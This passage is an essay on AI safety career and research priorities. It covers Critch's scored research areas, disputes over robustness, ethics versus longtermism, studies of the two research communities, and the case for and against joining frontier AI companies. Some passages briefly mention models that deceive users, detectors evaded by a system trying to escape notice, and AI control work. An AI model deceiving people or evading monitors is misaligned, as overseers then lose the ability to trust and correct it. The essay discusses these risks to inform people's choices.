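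*Pragmatic AI Safety* partly answers this objection by saying that much of the paper's academic audience "would not have been receptive" to a full discussion of existential risk. That explains why the omission was useful, but not why it was fair. The group's publications provide a better defence. The dangers they described were real, and they said openly that they were emphasising long-term risks. Hendrycks then explained the omission in a public newsletter, and the later posts discuss work on many of the same problems as a way to reduce existential risk. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) also wrote a guide for AI researchers on analysing existential risk from AI, which uses the term freely. Anyone curious about the motive could therefore have found it easily.

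Some of the drawbacks are practical. The researcher might build an excellent detector that works because faults in hospital equipment occur at random. It would be little use against a system trying to escape notice, but if nobody has told her it might be needed for that, she has no reason to prefer a different design. Hendrycks and colleagues reduced this danger by asking for demanding versions of each problem, including defences against unforeseen attacks, but they could not anticipate every convenient assumption that thousands of researchers might make.

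Steinhardt was much more open in a 2015 essay, where he told other researchers that he was concerned with risks that could affect a large fraction of the world's population. By 2021 he was at Berkeley. This is only one career, and an essay doesn't have to get past conference reviewers, so his example can't show whether a candid version of the 2021 paper would have worked. But the student isn't trying to persuade a whole field. She can tell her supervisor why she cares about robustness, and doing so may get her a better thesis topic.

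### How research can make a rule possible

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) argued instead that technical work would help mainly by making AI easier to govern. He had earlier spent two years on a report with David Krueger, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, which his research centre, CHAI (2020), described as an attempt to relate 29 research directions to existential risk.

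He starts with what he calls a governance demand, which is social or political pressure for AI to have or avoid some effect on society. People may demand that AI be fair, or that it not lead to human extinction. A company can satisfy every customer and still fail to meet such a demand. Lawmakers are reluctant to require something that looks impossible, and a company that dislikes a proposed rule can say that nobody knows how to comply.

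Researchers can make it harder for companies to dismiss a demand as unreasonable by anticipating it and publishing methods for meeting it before the argument begins. Companies can easily dismiss a demand when the methods are ten years away. It is harder when they are one year away, and harder still once a competitor has adopted them. Critch called this work by researchers legitimising a demand, and considered it the most important work a computer scientist could do for existential safety. He wanted researchers to think about the demands that would arise over the next 10 to 30 years.

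Fairness was his example of a demand people were already making. Suppose a bank's model approves 90% of the applicants from one district who would repay a loan, but only 70% of those from another. Campaigners call this unfair, and the banks reply that no one can close the gap without ruining the model. Researchers then define fairness as equal approval rates among people who would repay, and publish a training method that brings both districts to 85% with a small increase in bad loans. The regulator now has a definition to put in a rule and evidence that a bank can comply. If one bank adopts the method voluntarily, the others will find it hard to keep saying it can't be done.

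The figures and the bank are invented, and a real dispute would be messier, partly because researchers have several competing definitions of fairness. Critch didn't think this disagreement mattered much. He cared more that technical people were thinking about fairness at all. He also insisted that they not exaggerate. If the method worked only on one bank's records and its inventors claimed it worked more widely, the rule would fail, and lawmakers would have reason to distrust the next researchers who said something was feasible.

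Critch's argument that fairness research, such as work on fair loans, helps with human survival is indirect. Meeting one demand on AI companies strengthens the idea that the public may make demands of them, including larger ones. Fairness research also makes engineers consider whole societies rather than single users. He thought that people fight less when they consider their treatment fair, and fairness may also be a reason not to let a few companies or countries gain all the power from AI. He admitted that most researchers in the area had not been thinking about existential safety.

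In the comments on Critch's post, Koen Holtman questioned whether missing technology was what held regulation back. He had worked for a company that made medical equipment, some of it containing AI. Such companies have to document every step of development, and a regulator can audit the records and keep a product off the market. Holtman argued that governments could impose the same duties on other powerful AI systems without waiting for any advance in fairness or interpretability. He seems right about records and audits. But auditors would still need a way to detect whether a model is deceiving its users, so Critch's mechanism still applies to rules about what a system does.

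Daniel Filan, another commenter, worried that Critch was too friendly to public demands in general. Established companies sometimes capture their regulators and use the rules to keep out competitors, and voters can demand restrictions on things they don't understand. Critch disagreed with parts of this, but accepted that researchers should serve only legitimate demands. A student who follows his advice therefore has to judge policy as well as mathematics, and a doctorate in machine learning may not teach her to judge policy.

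### Critch's scores

Critch scored ten areas of research on how much they would help existential safety, on educational value (how much the work would teach a researcher who cares about existential safety), and on neglect. He judged neglect by how far technical progress fell short of what he thought the world needed, so a fashionable area could still score highly. The table shows eight of the areas, with scores out of 10.

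| Area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Avoiding side effects | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of agents and their decisions) | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
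| Out-of-distribution robustness | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

He called the scores "entirely subjective" and said that he had barely adjusted them for other researchers' opinions. The scores have no units, so an 8 does not mean eight times as much good as a 1. In the post he called the educational value of robustness moderate and gave it 4, but in a later reply to a critic he called it high.

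Critch's ranking is still informative because it differs so much from the earlier lists. Steinhardt put value learning first among his five projects. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" included robustness to changed conditions among its five problems, and the topic was prominent again in 2021. Critch gave the closest equivalents of both the lowest score in his table. Someone who accepts the general case for working on adjacent problems could therefore follow one of these experts into a topic that another considers nearly useless.

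Interpretability scored well because it lets developers check what they have built and helps outsiders hold them responsible. Critch thought its greatest use might be between institutions. Governments that rely heavily on AI may not be able to tell what each other are doing, and they could cooperate more easily if they could inspect each other's systems to some extent. He expected the area to become much less neglected by 2030 because companies would want it for their own products, and said he might lose enthusiasm if commercial or military aims took over.

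Accountability scored 8 for helpfulness, mainly because people who learn to hold AI systems to account will probably start to do the same with the companies that make them. It scored only 3 for education. Agent foundations scored low for helpfulness but highest for education. Critch thought it was the best area for exposing mistaken assumptions about existential safety, but feared that people could misuse its results. So a student who wants to learn should choose a different topic from one who wants to produce useful results.

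Most alignment work tries to make one system do what one person or institution wants. All the scores reflect Critch's expectation that this would not be enough, because a world full of obedient systems working for rival owners could still go disastrously wrong. He therefore favoured areas that deal with many people at once. Several commenters gave more weight to the danger that a single powerful system would pursue something nobody wanted. If they are right, preference learning deserves a score far above 1.

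### The argument over robustness

The low score for robustness matters most to the student, and Critch gave two reasons for it. The first was that researchers in the area seldom think deeply about society, so he believed that they, as a group, did not see the consequences of what they help to build. The second was that companies will pay for robustness anyway, because they need reliable products, and will use each advance to release AI sooner.

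The second reason depends on how companies decide when to release a system. Suppose a company will release a product once it is 95% reliable. A breakthrough in robustness moves the release from 2030 to 2029, but the product is still 95% reliable, so society is no safer and has one less year to prepare.

Paul Christiano, who helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, thought it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together. In a simple version of his model, a company releases a system when its scores for reliability and speed add up to 10. Without the breakthrough, it might release one that scores 4 for reliability and 6 for speed. If the breakthrough raises reliability to 6, the company can release the system with a speed of only 4. People get a slower but more reliable product, so the research has made it safer.

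Critch replied that reliability matters so much in real decisions that it can be treated as roughly the only factor. Neither he nor Christiano offered data on past releases. The importance of reliability probably varies by product, since a hospital will wait for a reliable diagnosis while users of a free chatbot put up with mistakes.

Hendrycks and colleagues accepted that companies have incentives to make their systems partly robust, but thought those incentives too weak for rare events outside anyone's experience. A carmaker loses customers if its cars misread ordinary stop signs, but it loses very little by neglecting a once-in-a-century event until that event happens. If existential risk comes mainly from such events, Critch's low score may be right for most robustness research but too low for the kind Hendrycks and colleagues wanted.

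Rohin Shah made a different objection, using Critch's own mechanism. He argued that most public demands on AI will require systems to have a vaguely described property, such as fairness. Researchers will then have to train systems to have the property, using methods like those of preference learning, and do robustness research to make sure the systems keep it in unfamiliar situations. For example, Shah expected that within a decade this combination would ensure that language systems almost never deceived people into thinking they were human. He therefore saw preference learning and robustness, two of the areas Critch scored lowest, as among the best tools for meeting the demands Critch cared about.

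The student could use Shah's point to choose a thesis. She could study whether a model that admits to being a machine in testing still does so when users speak another language, pretend to be in distress or offer it a reason to lie. A regulator might want to require this behaviour, and she could explain to a sceptical colleague how it relates to more capable systems. A method that makes an image classifier two percentage points more accurate in fog, by contrast, would be open to both of Critch's criticisms. Before she accepts the place, she can ask whether the professor would supervise a thesis on the first topic.

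## The case for counting present-day benefits in their own right

Critch and Hendrycks judged present-day problems by how solving them might affect existential risk. Many researchers work on bias, privacy, reliability or misuse because the work helps people now, and they would continue even if they knew it made no difference to the distant future.

Hospital software illustrates their point. Dramsch (2023), in *The siren call of AI alignment*, mentions medical vision models that rely on the code of hospitals that treat advanced cases instead of on signs of disease. Such a model scores well on scans from those hospitals, but it may miss the same disease in a patient at a small clinic. Suppose the professor lets the student write her thesis on interpretability for medical models instead of robustness. She builds a tool that marks the parts of a scan a model relied on, and a radiologist notices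 that the model was using a label in the corner. Patients at that hospital benefit the same year, and the student can think the work worth doing without having an opinion about the year 2200.

### Researchers who reject longtermism

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors on a well-known paper about the dangers of large language models replied through DAIR (2023), the research institute she founded. They called longtermism a dangerous ideology that ignores the harm AI systems already do. The harms they listed were the exploitation of workers, mass data theft, synthetic media that reproduce oppression and pollute public information, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws that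 make companies disclose their training data and answer for their products' output. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, such as immigrants at automated borders and workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering AI output.

Margaret Mitchell, one of the co-authors, gave a more personal reason in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

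In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) ask who decides what counts as a catastrophe. Frontier AI companies publish frameworks that commit them to act when a model becomes dangerous enough. These frameworks set thresholds for help with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but only NVIDIA's and Cohere's set one for a model that works much worse for one racial group than another. Yet racial harm from deployed systems is well documented. One health algorithm, for example, referred too few Black patients.

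Some of these critics also attack longtermism's origins. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces a paper by Gebru and Émile Torres that traces the pursuit of AGI to a family of ideas that includes longtermism and has roots in eugenics. This history may explain why some people distrust the movement, but it can't settle whether advanced AI is dangerous. Silva's complaint about thresholds is stronger because it doesn't depend on the history and anyone can check it by reading the frameworks.

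Another common criticism is that talk of long-term risk distracts from what companies are doing now. Dramsch compares it to a magician's misdirection. According to Dramsch, companies that had recently fired their ethics teams publicly called for rules about humanity's survival while privately lobbying to weaken the European Union's AI Act.

Silva's paper has data on part of this charge. It used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, while ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% and rose in number from 318 to 1,213. If safety had drawn large numbers of researchers away from ethics, the ethics share should have fallen. But that share might have grown without the competition, and paper counts don't measure the attention of ministers, journalists and funders, which is mostly what the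 critics say they have lost.

The same count makes it harder to describe the safety papers as mainly about catastrophe. Of these papers, 72% were about interpretability, attacking models to find their weaknesses, or training models to behave well. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, dealt with deceptive models, control, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, although much of the work on those topics never goes to conferences.

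### What "near-term" and "long-term" mix together

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" hide what people disagree about. One definition they discuss mixes timing with technology, calling an issue near-term if society is grappling with it today and long-term if it arises mainly with much more advanced AI. A present-day algorithm that entrenches inequality for a century fits neither category well, so researchers may overlook it.

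They separate four dimensions, each a matter of degree, and the student's medical thesis lands in a different place on each:

- Capabilities: how advanced the AI is. Her tool is for image models that hospitals already use, so it sits close to the present.
- Impacts: how far ahead the effects reach. Patients benefit at once, but if hospitals get into the habit of refusing models nobody can explain, the habit could last for decades.
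- Certainty: how well people understand the problem. Researchers know that models take shortcuts, and a trial could show whether radiologists catch more of them with her tool.
- Extremity: how large the harm could be. A faulty model in a thousand hospitals could kill many people, but it would not end civilisation.

The label "near-term" fits the thesis's capabilities but is misleading about its impacts, and it doesn't show why she chose the thesis. Prunkl and Whittlestone trace such choices to both normative and empirical beliefs. The normative beliefs concern questions such as whether people owe more to those alive today than to those not yet born, or whether the worst-off should come first. The empirical beliefs concern questions such as how fast AI will improve and whether anyone can influence the outcome.

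People often mistake an empirical disagreement for a moral one. Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher, said in 2015 that he didn't worry about advanced AI for the same reason that he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. He meant that nobody could work on it productively yet, which is compatible with any view of how much future people matter. His comparison is weaker now that organisations such as Apollo Research test existing models for deception, although those tests may not apply to later systems. Similarly, Oren Etzioni cited a survey of experts who thought superhuman AI was a long way off, and Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Nick Bostrom's argument about AI risk didn't assume it was close.

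So a longtermist could choose the medical thesis because she doubts that anything else she does would have a lasting effect. Someone who cares only about people alive today could choose the nonprofit because she expects dangerous AI within their lifetimes.

### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing on the reasons

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, propose that the two camps cooperate without settling any of this. They borrow from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same measure for different reasons without trying to resolve their differences. Such agreements suit urgent practical problems where the underlying dispute won't end soon. Their best-known example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. For AI, they suggest norms for publishing research that others could misuse, limits on military systems, measures against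 disinformation, and protection from hidden manipulation.

DAIR's reply to the pause letter rejects nearly all of the letter's claims about why AI is dangerous, but endorses its request for watermarks and other ways to tell synthetic media from real media.

A regulator might propose that companies selling diagnostic models must show which features of a scan the models use. A patients' group and a longtermist could both support this rule without persuading each other of their reasons. The patients' group would support it because misdiagnosed people suffer, and the longtermist because, as Critch argued about fairness, meeting one public demand makes later demands on AI companies easier to press.

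The agreement breaks down when the next decision depends on why each side supported it. If the regulator can hire ten more inspectors, the patients' group will want them in clinics that serve poor districts, and the longtermist will want them at frontier companies. Stix and Maas call such agreements brittle, because the parties don't know in advance which question will divide them. An early deal can also end a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. The worst result, in their view, is an agreement on a principle so vague that it commits nobody, such as a promise to develop AI responsibly, because the two sides then stop debating principles without getting a policy.

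Their evidence that unity helps is a few historical cases. They say that a public quarrel in 2003 reduced debate about nanotechnology to a caricature, and that scientists who agreed on opposing missile defences helped to bring about the 1972 treaty. Each outcome also had other causes, so these cases illustrate the claim but don't prove it.

### Careers between the two communities

If cooperation is possible, the student might build a career on it. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped who already works with whom. They used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They labelled each paper as safety, ethics or mixed by its keywords, and each author by their papers. They then linked co-authors, leaving out anyone with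 only one paper, to form a network of 4,564 people.

By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. They also looked at shortest paths, meaning the fewest steps from one author to another through shared papers. If Ana wrote with Ben and Ben wrote with Chloe, Ana is two steps from Chloe. The 1% of authors with the most co-authors, about 46 people, lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics.

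Much of this effect comes from the shape of the network, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that a few go-betweens hold the field together. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the paths. When they rewired the links at random but kept each author's number of links the same, the figure was 38.3%. People with many co-authors lie between almost any two groups. Removing the 100 best-connected authors eliminated the paths through the top 1%, but it did so in the randomised networks as well.

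Other results suggest that the gap is real but narrower than the headline figure implies. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other, against 21.5% with random labels. But only 15.0% of pairs within ethics could do so, so ethics researchers were slightly harder to connect with one another than with safety researchers. Also, 51% of the authors in the network counted as mixed, which is easy to qualify for because the safety keywords include "interpretability" and the ethics keywords include "AI in healthcare". The student's thesis could make her a mixed author even if she had not met anyone from either community.

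The study shows that people do publish on both subjects, and that the best-connected of them link many other researchers. It doesn't follow anyone over time or record who got jobs, grants or influence. The 46 may be central because they worked with both sides, or because they run large laboratories and put their names on many papers. A doctoral student who writes one paper with each side would not become as central.

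Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined the content of papers rather than their authorship. A language model scored 3,555 papers on how seriously they engaged with the other field and how far they combined the two. It put 95.4% in a category called disengagement, and only 59 papers did both well. The category boundaries are imprecise, since the researchers' own scores agreed only moderately with the model's until they had read its explanations and revised some of their judgements.

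The fields' shared concerns included interpretability, which favours the medical thesis. None of the 59 papers dealt with robustness to attack, the professor's original subject, although about a fifth of the disengaged papers did. Some methods for reducing toxic speech have made models treat marginalised groups worse, and one useful project would be to test whether a defence against attacks does similar harm. The lack of robustness work among the 59 papers might be an opportunity, or it might exist because few departments would hire someone who did that work.

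### Three ways to weigh present benefit

People can support the same policy for different reasons, but the student can't spend the same year at both the university and the nonprofit. She has to decide how much weight to give the patients relative to the long-term future, and there are at least three ways to do that.

She could use present benefit as a tie-breaker, ranking jobs by their long-term effects and considering the people they help now only when those effects are equal. She could give it a fixed share of her working life because she is morally uncertain about whether people who don't yet exist have the same claim on her as people who do. If she is 40% confident that only present people count, that share would be 40%. Or she could convert both kinds of benefit into one unit and add them up.

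Suppose she is planning ten years of her career and has three kinds of work to choose from. The figures are invented, and I assume she does the same amount of good in each year she spends in a given job.

| Work | Long-term benefit per year | Present benefit per year | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing research models for deception, at the nonprofit | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Testing chatbots already in use for deception, at the nonprofit | 10 | 2 | 12 |
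| Interpretability for medical models, at the university | 4 | 9 | 13 |

Under the tie-breaker, the two nonprofit projects are equal in long-term benefit, so she spends all ten years testing chatbots because that project also helps people now. Under the fixed share, she spends four years on medical models, about the length of a doctorate, and six on chatbots. Under the single sum, medical models score higher, 13 to 12, so she works on them for all ten years.

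Each method has a drawback. Exact ties hardly ever happen, so a student who follows the tie-breaker strictly would accept any loss to patients for a long-term gain of 0.1. The fixed share gives medical work four years whether it does 9 units of good a year or 900, as long as it remains the best way to help people now. Some will see this as a fault, but it also means that medical work keeps its four years however large the claimed long-term benefits are. The sum does take size into account, so its result depends on the exchange rate between the two kinds of benefit. If long-term benefit counted for a fifth more, the chatbot option would score higher, by 14 to 13.8.

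### When the future swamps the sum

Longtermists object that a fifth is far too low. When Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was asked about present dangers such as biometric surveillance, he replied, in a remark that Silva quotes, that once everyone is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". Suppose that ten years of medical work would save 50 patients, and that ten years at the nonprofit would lower the chance of extinction by one in a billion. If a trillion people will live in the future unless humanity dies out first, the nonprofit work saves 1,000 lives on average, 20 times as many as the medical work. If the future holds 100 trillion people, it saves 2,000 times as many. On this view, present benefits still count, but they almost never change which job does more good.

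The usual reply is that nobody knows the long-term figure. A hospital can count the diagnoses it missed before and after it adopted the tool, but nobody can observe a one-in-a-billion change in the chance of extinction, because history happens only once. It is even unclear whether the long-term work would lower or raise that chance, since a reassuring result on a test for deception might lead a company to release a system it would otherwise have held back.

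Let p be the probability that the nonprofit work lowers the risk by one in a billion, and suppose that otherwise it raises the risk by the same amount. With a trillion future people, the expected number of lives saved is:

1,000 × (2p − 1)

If p is 51%, that comes to 20 lives, fewer than the 50 patients. She would need to be more than 52.5% confident that the nonprofit's work helps for it to save more lives in expectation. But with 100 trillion future people the threshold falls to 50.025%, so ordinary doubt about whether the work helps is no longer enough to favor the patients. The reply then needs the stronger claim that she has no grounds for choosing any particular value of p. If she believes this about effects centuries away, she may reasonably set them aside and decide by the effects she can foresee. But she should then set aside the medical work's unforeseeable effects over the centuries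 too.

Even if she counts only people alive today, helping the patients may not save more lives. Extinction in the next few decades would kill about eight billion people who are alive now. Lowering its chance by one in a billion would save eight of them on average, which is fewer than 50, but lowering it by one in a hundred million would save 80. She has to guess which figure is closer to the truth, and the nonprofit can't measure the difference for her.

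## The case for and against taking a job at a frontier AI company

The student's third offer comes from a company that might build a dangerous system. People with her worries could once avoid such companies without giving up much, but these companies now have the most capable models, far more computing power than a nonprofit, and many of the jobs. Glass.ai's count of safety staff at four of them is more than a third of 80,000 Hours' estimate for the whole field of alignment and control, although the two figures cover somewhat different people.

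Access matters because safety research has to reach the people who train and release models. If the student invents a better test for deception while working at the nonprofit, someone at a company has to read about it, decide it is worth using and build it in. At the company, persuading colleagues to use it would be part of her manager's job. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, written by a researcher who had just accepted a safety post, makes this argument and adds that employees can experiment on unreleased models. But the researcher thinks outsiders do some work better. Redwood Research pioneered AI control, and the companies adopted it later. METR and Apollo Research are also freer to say publicly that a company released a model too soon.

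### Safety, engineering and commercial jobs

How much good or harm someone would do at a frontier AI company depends heavily on the job. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, updated August 2024) recommends considering jobs aimed at reducing catastrophic risk, such as alignment research, writing the rules for releasing models, and information security to prevent models from being stolen. 80,000 Hours thinks people in these jobs can reduce the danger even at a company that increases it overall.

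It advises readers to avoid most other jobs unless they trust the company's leaders enough to want the company to succeed. An engineer can make the next model more powerful, and a fundraiser can bring in the money to build it. According to one expert the organisation consulted, commercial work such as raising money or creating excitement for a company can speed the company up a great deal while teaching few skills that a safety group could use.

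Engineering jobs also differ in how much they speed up AI development. 80,000 Hours believes that training larger models on more data does the most to hasten very powerful AI, while adapting a finished model or building an application on it contributes less. The student has been offered a job working on the software for training runs, which is near the harmful end of this range. Safety work can also speed up AI development. For example, researchers use people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to behave better, which has made models both easier to control and more useful to customers.

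She might be able to take the engineering job and move to a safety team later, but 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for safety jobs try out for other roles instead.

### What 11 experts advised

Before writing the review, 80,000 Hours asked 22 people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take jobs that advance AI capabilities. Eleven answered, and 80,000 Hours published their replies in full in *Anonymous advice*. It had chosen people who it thought were well informed and who it knew disagreed, and half didn't reply, so counting the answers on each side would tell us little.

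Expert 8 wanted people who worry about existential risk to be prominent throughout machine learning. The expert thought that safety researchers do much of their good by influencing norms and organisations, and that other specialists will eventually have to put safety ideas into practice. The downside seemed small, since about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, and one more person would increase that number by only 1/6,000.

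As a rough estimate, if AI progress depends on 6,000 equally productive researchers, one more brings later advances forward by about an hour and a half for each year she works. A thousand safety researchers then each lose that much time, or two months of one person's time in total. She makes up for this if each year at the company lets her do two extra months of safety research later.

Expert 9 would reject the assumption that researchers are equally productive, because this expert thinks a few of the best make a large share of the progress. If the student did as much as ten average researchers, the safety field would lose 20 months of work for each year she spent in the job. Better training software speeds up everyone who uses it, so a good engineer in the job she has been offered could be closer to ten average researchers than to one. The loss also grows with the size of the safety field.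 If 3,000 people are working on safety when the critical systems arrive, each lost hour will mean three times as much lost work.

Expert 3 thought that the harm of hastening AI completely outweighed any cultural influence. This expert imagined a safety problem that would take 20 years to solve without an AGI to study and 10 years with one, in a world that survives for only five years after the first AGI. People could solve half the problem in those five years, but they would need ten years before AGI to solve the other half, and anything that brings AGI closer would cut into those ten years. Expert 3 also pointed out that conscientious people affect the culture by refusing such work, and that they lose this effect when they join.

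Whether to take such a job may depend partly on its seniority. Expert 4 favoured taking a very senior capabilities job to lobby for safety, but opposed taking a junior one for that purpose. Expert 10 thought that people worried too much about speeding up AI, but still advised employees to spend at least 95% of their working time doing their jobs well, because managers listen more to criticism from high performers. A new engineer would therefore need years of good work on training software before her objections carried much weight.

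80,000 Hours concluded that influencing a company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to join, though it could be a bonus. It warns that employees who argue badly for caution can leave colleagues thinking the case for it is weak.

Expert 6's advice is the most useful for the student's choice between the university and the company. Most student projects have little effect on when AGI arrives, so she could choose a thesis mainly for what it would teach her. But Expert 6 advised against work that makes training large models more efficient, even when it would help someone's career, unless it clearly benefited alignment or came with careful safeguards, and the company's offer currently meets neither condition.

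### If someone else would take the job

80,000 Hours has both moral and practical objections to excusing harmful work because somebody else would do it. A company that hires an engineer probably expects her to do the job better than the next candidate. High pay and rapid hiring also suggest that the company can't find enough good engineers, in which case hiring her increases the amount of work it gets done. Even if she displaces someone, that person might join a rival, and the industry would still have gained an engineer.

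The same reasoning applies to safety jobs, where the next candidate may be nearly as good. Someone who excuses her work on training software because another engineer would have done it can't also take full credit for safety research that another researcher would have done. The two cases may differ, since 80,000 Hours says some safety jobs are very hard to fill, but she would have to find out whether hers was one of them.

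Some people accept that the work does harm and expect to make up for it later. Expert 1 thought the good that comes from what a junior employee learns probably outweighs the harm from her contribution to capabilities. 80,000 Hours is wary of this argument because people can use it to justify unethical acts, and recommends looking hard for another way to get the same experience. It does not say that the argument is always wrong.

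### Carlsmith and Rogero

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Coefficient Giving for Anthropic in November 2025, after nearly seven years of work on AI risk, to help write the document that describes how Anthropic's AI model, Claude, should behave. In June 2025, Joe Rogero had published *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab*, in which he says his answer to software engineers considering such a job is always no.

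Both sides agree about much of the danger. Carlsmith thinks there is at least a 10% chance that technology like Anthropic's will destroy humanity's future. He believes that no company has an adequate plan for building systems far more capable than people, and that a wiser world wouldn't allow any company to try.

He joined because he thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure of this than he would like. A frontier company can set an example of good practice, publish evidence that its models behave dangerously, and support regulation. When he imagines the industry without Anthropic, he feels worse about the future. He also thinks it can be right to work for a harmful company if one's work there does enough good.

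Rogero doubts that any researcher can separate her work from her employer's in this way. He thinks most safety research at these companies either improves the next product or gives the company an excuse to continue, whatever the researcher intended. This dispute resembles the one between Critch and Christiano over robustness, and both depend on how companies decide when to release a model, which is unknown.

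Rogero is also sceptical of people who join to warn the public. Companies reserve their most sensitive information for senior staff, and an employee who speaks out will probably lose access to it, so she gets only one chance. She may wait too long for proof that would convince an outsider. He rejects training as a reason to join, too, because the hiring standard is so high that anyone who gets in could already do good research elsewhere. The student, for example, has an offer from the nonprofit.

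Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, told Wiblin in July 2025 that progress would slow only slightly if everybody with such worries left the industry. He reasoned that the remaining companies don't want to slow down and would pick up the investment and much of the talent. He would welcome slower progress but thinks the departures would do harm on balance. His wife is Anthropic's co-founder and president, so he has a large financial stake in the company, as he acknowledges. Rogero's post appeared on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the employers Rogero recommends instead.

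Carlsmith sees two weaknesses in his own case for joining Anthropic. If most of the danger comes from systems that disobey their instructions, writing better instructions won't help much. Anthropic may also be hiring too many of the field's safety researchers. He took the job despite both doubts because it suited his background unusually well. That reason doesn't apply to an engineer on training runs, who would have to believe that speeding up this particular company is good for the world.

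Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, claims that recruits can influence other companies before their first day. When someone joins because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, he asks that person to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice after a few recruits have done this. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes him in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), suspects that some recruits name the practice to seem like a good fit. The student could try the same thing without joining any company, by telling the company why she chose the nonprofit.

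### How people change

Expert 4 described somebody who joins OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, makes friends among the researchers and comes to admire what they build. Eventually this person agrees that the risk from AI is overblown, without having heard an argument that would have convinced them at the start. This is value drift, and it can feel the same as changing one's mind because of a good argument. Carlsmith won't promise to keep his present opinions, since his new colleagues may be right about some things.

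Expert 1 noticed that people at these companies tend to think alignment will be fairly easy, and attributed much of this optimism to conformity and wishful thinking. Some of them probably thought so before they joined, which would have made them more willing to join.

Money can have a similar effect. Companies pay their staff partly in shares, and employees usually have to stay for several years to receive them all. An employee who argues for delaying a model may be arguing against her own financial interest. When Carlsmith announced his move, one reader urged him to refuse the shares. An Anthropic employee replied that they rarely thought about the value of their shares when proposing something costly to the company, and another reader answered that people don't notice everything that influences them. Carlsmith decided to accept the shares for now and reconsider later, partly because he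 could donate some of the money.

Leaving an AI company doesn't always free a person to criticise it. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to get departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or revealing that the agreements existed. According to 80,000 Hours, the company stopped after a public outcry. Such an agreement can keep a warning from the public even if the person who signs it hasn't changed her mind.

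Nobody seems to have measured how often people's values drift at frontier companies. The nearest data come from the effective altruism movement. Joey Savoie's *Empirical data on value drift* (2018) followed up 38 people he had met in his first year in the movement. Todd's *More empirical data on value drift* (2020) added data on several more groups, including early staff and volunteers of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA).

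| Group | People | Years | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savoie's most committed contacts | 16 | 5 | 7 became less committed |
| Savoie's less committed contacts | 22 | 5 | 14 became less committed |
| CEA's team in 2011 | 17 | 9 | 3 left, 2 became less involved |
| Everyone at a CEA retreat in 2014 | 69 | 6 | about 10 left |
| Speakers at the retreat | 24 | 6 | 1 left |
| Staff at the retreat | 14 | 6 | none left, 2 became less involved |
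| People who made the career changes 80,000 Hours valued most | about 27 | about 2 | none left |

Savoie found the results frightening, since more than half of his contacts had become less committed. But most of the seven in his first group had only moved down to the level of the second, and about two had dropped out. Todd estimated that around 10% of the most engaged people with friends in the movement would leave or do less within five years. For people who had pledged part of their income but were otherwise not very involved, he estimated 40%.

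The samples are small, and the people who classified them often relied on what they knew about acquaintances. The samples also measure the wrong thing for the student's purpose. Todd counted people as having dropped out only if they had both left the community and stopped doing work that its members consider valuable. An engineer who moved from a safety team to making models more powerful might keep the same friends and say she was reducing risk, so probably nobody would count her as a dropout.

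Surveys of people trained in AI safety provide slightly more relevant evidence. Of the 72 alumni who answered a MATS survey in 2024, one was working on capabilities, but more than half of those contacted didn't answer. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* lists two others working on capabilities who replied later. Two of the three were helping with pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at Anthropic. The review of more than 600 fellowship alumni found about 30 working at frontier companies outside the safety teams. These figures don't show whether anyone changed their mind, because some may have planned such a career all along.

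Even a modest risk of drift matters to a student who plans to learn first and help later. In a hypothetical case, she could do one unit of good a year for 14 years at the nonprofit, or none for four years at the company and then two units a year for ten years after leaving. The second plan produces 20 units if she is certain to leave on time. With a 10% chance that she never leaves, it produces 18 on average. At 30% it produces 14, the same as the nonprofit, and at 40% it produces 12. Todd's estimates for different kinds of people therefore fall on both sides of the break-even point.

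The proposed precautions mostly concern friends, money and memory. 80,000 Hours, the experts it surveyed, and Meissner, in *Concrete ways to reduce risks of value drift* (2018), suggest that she:

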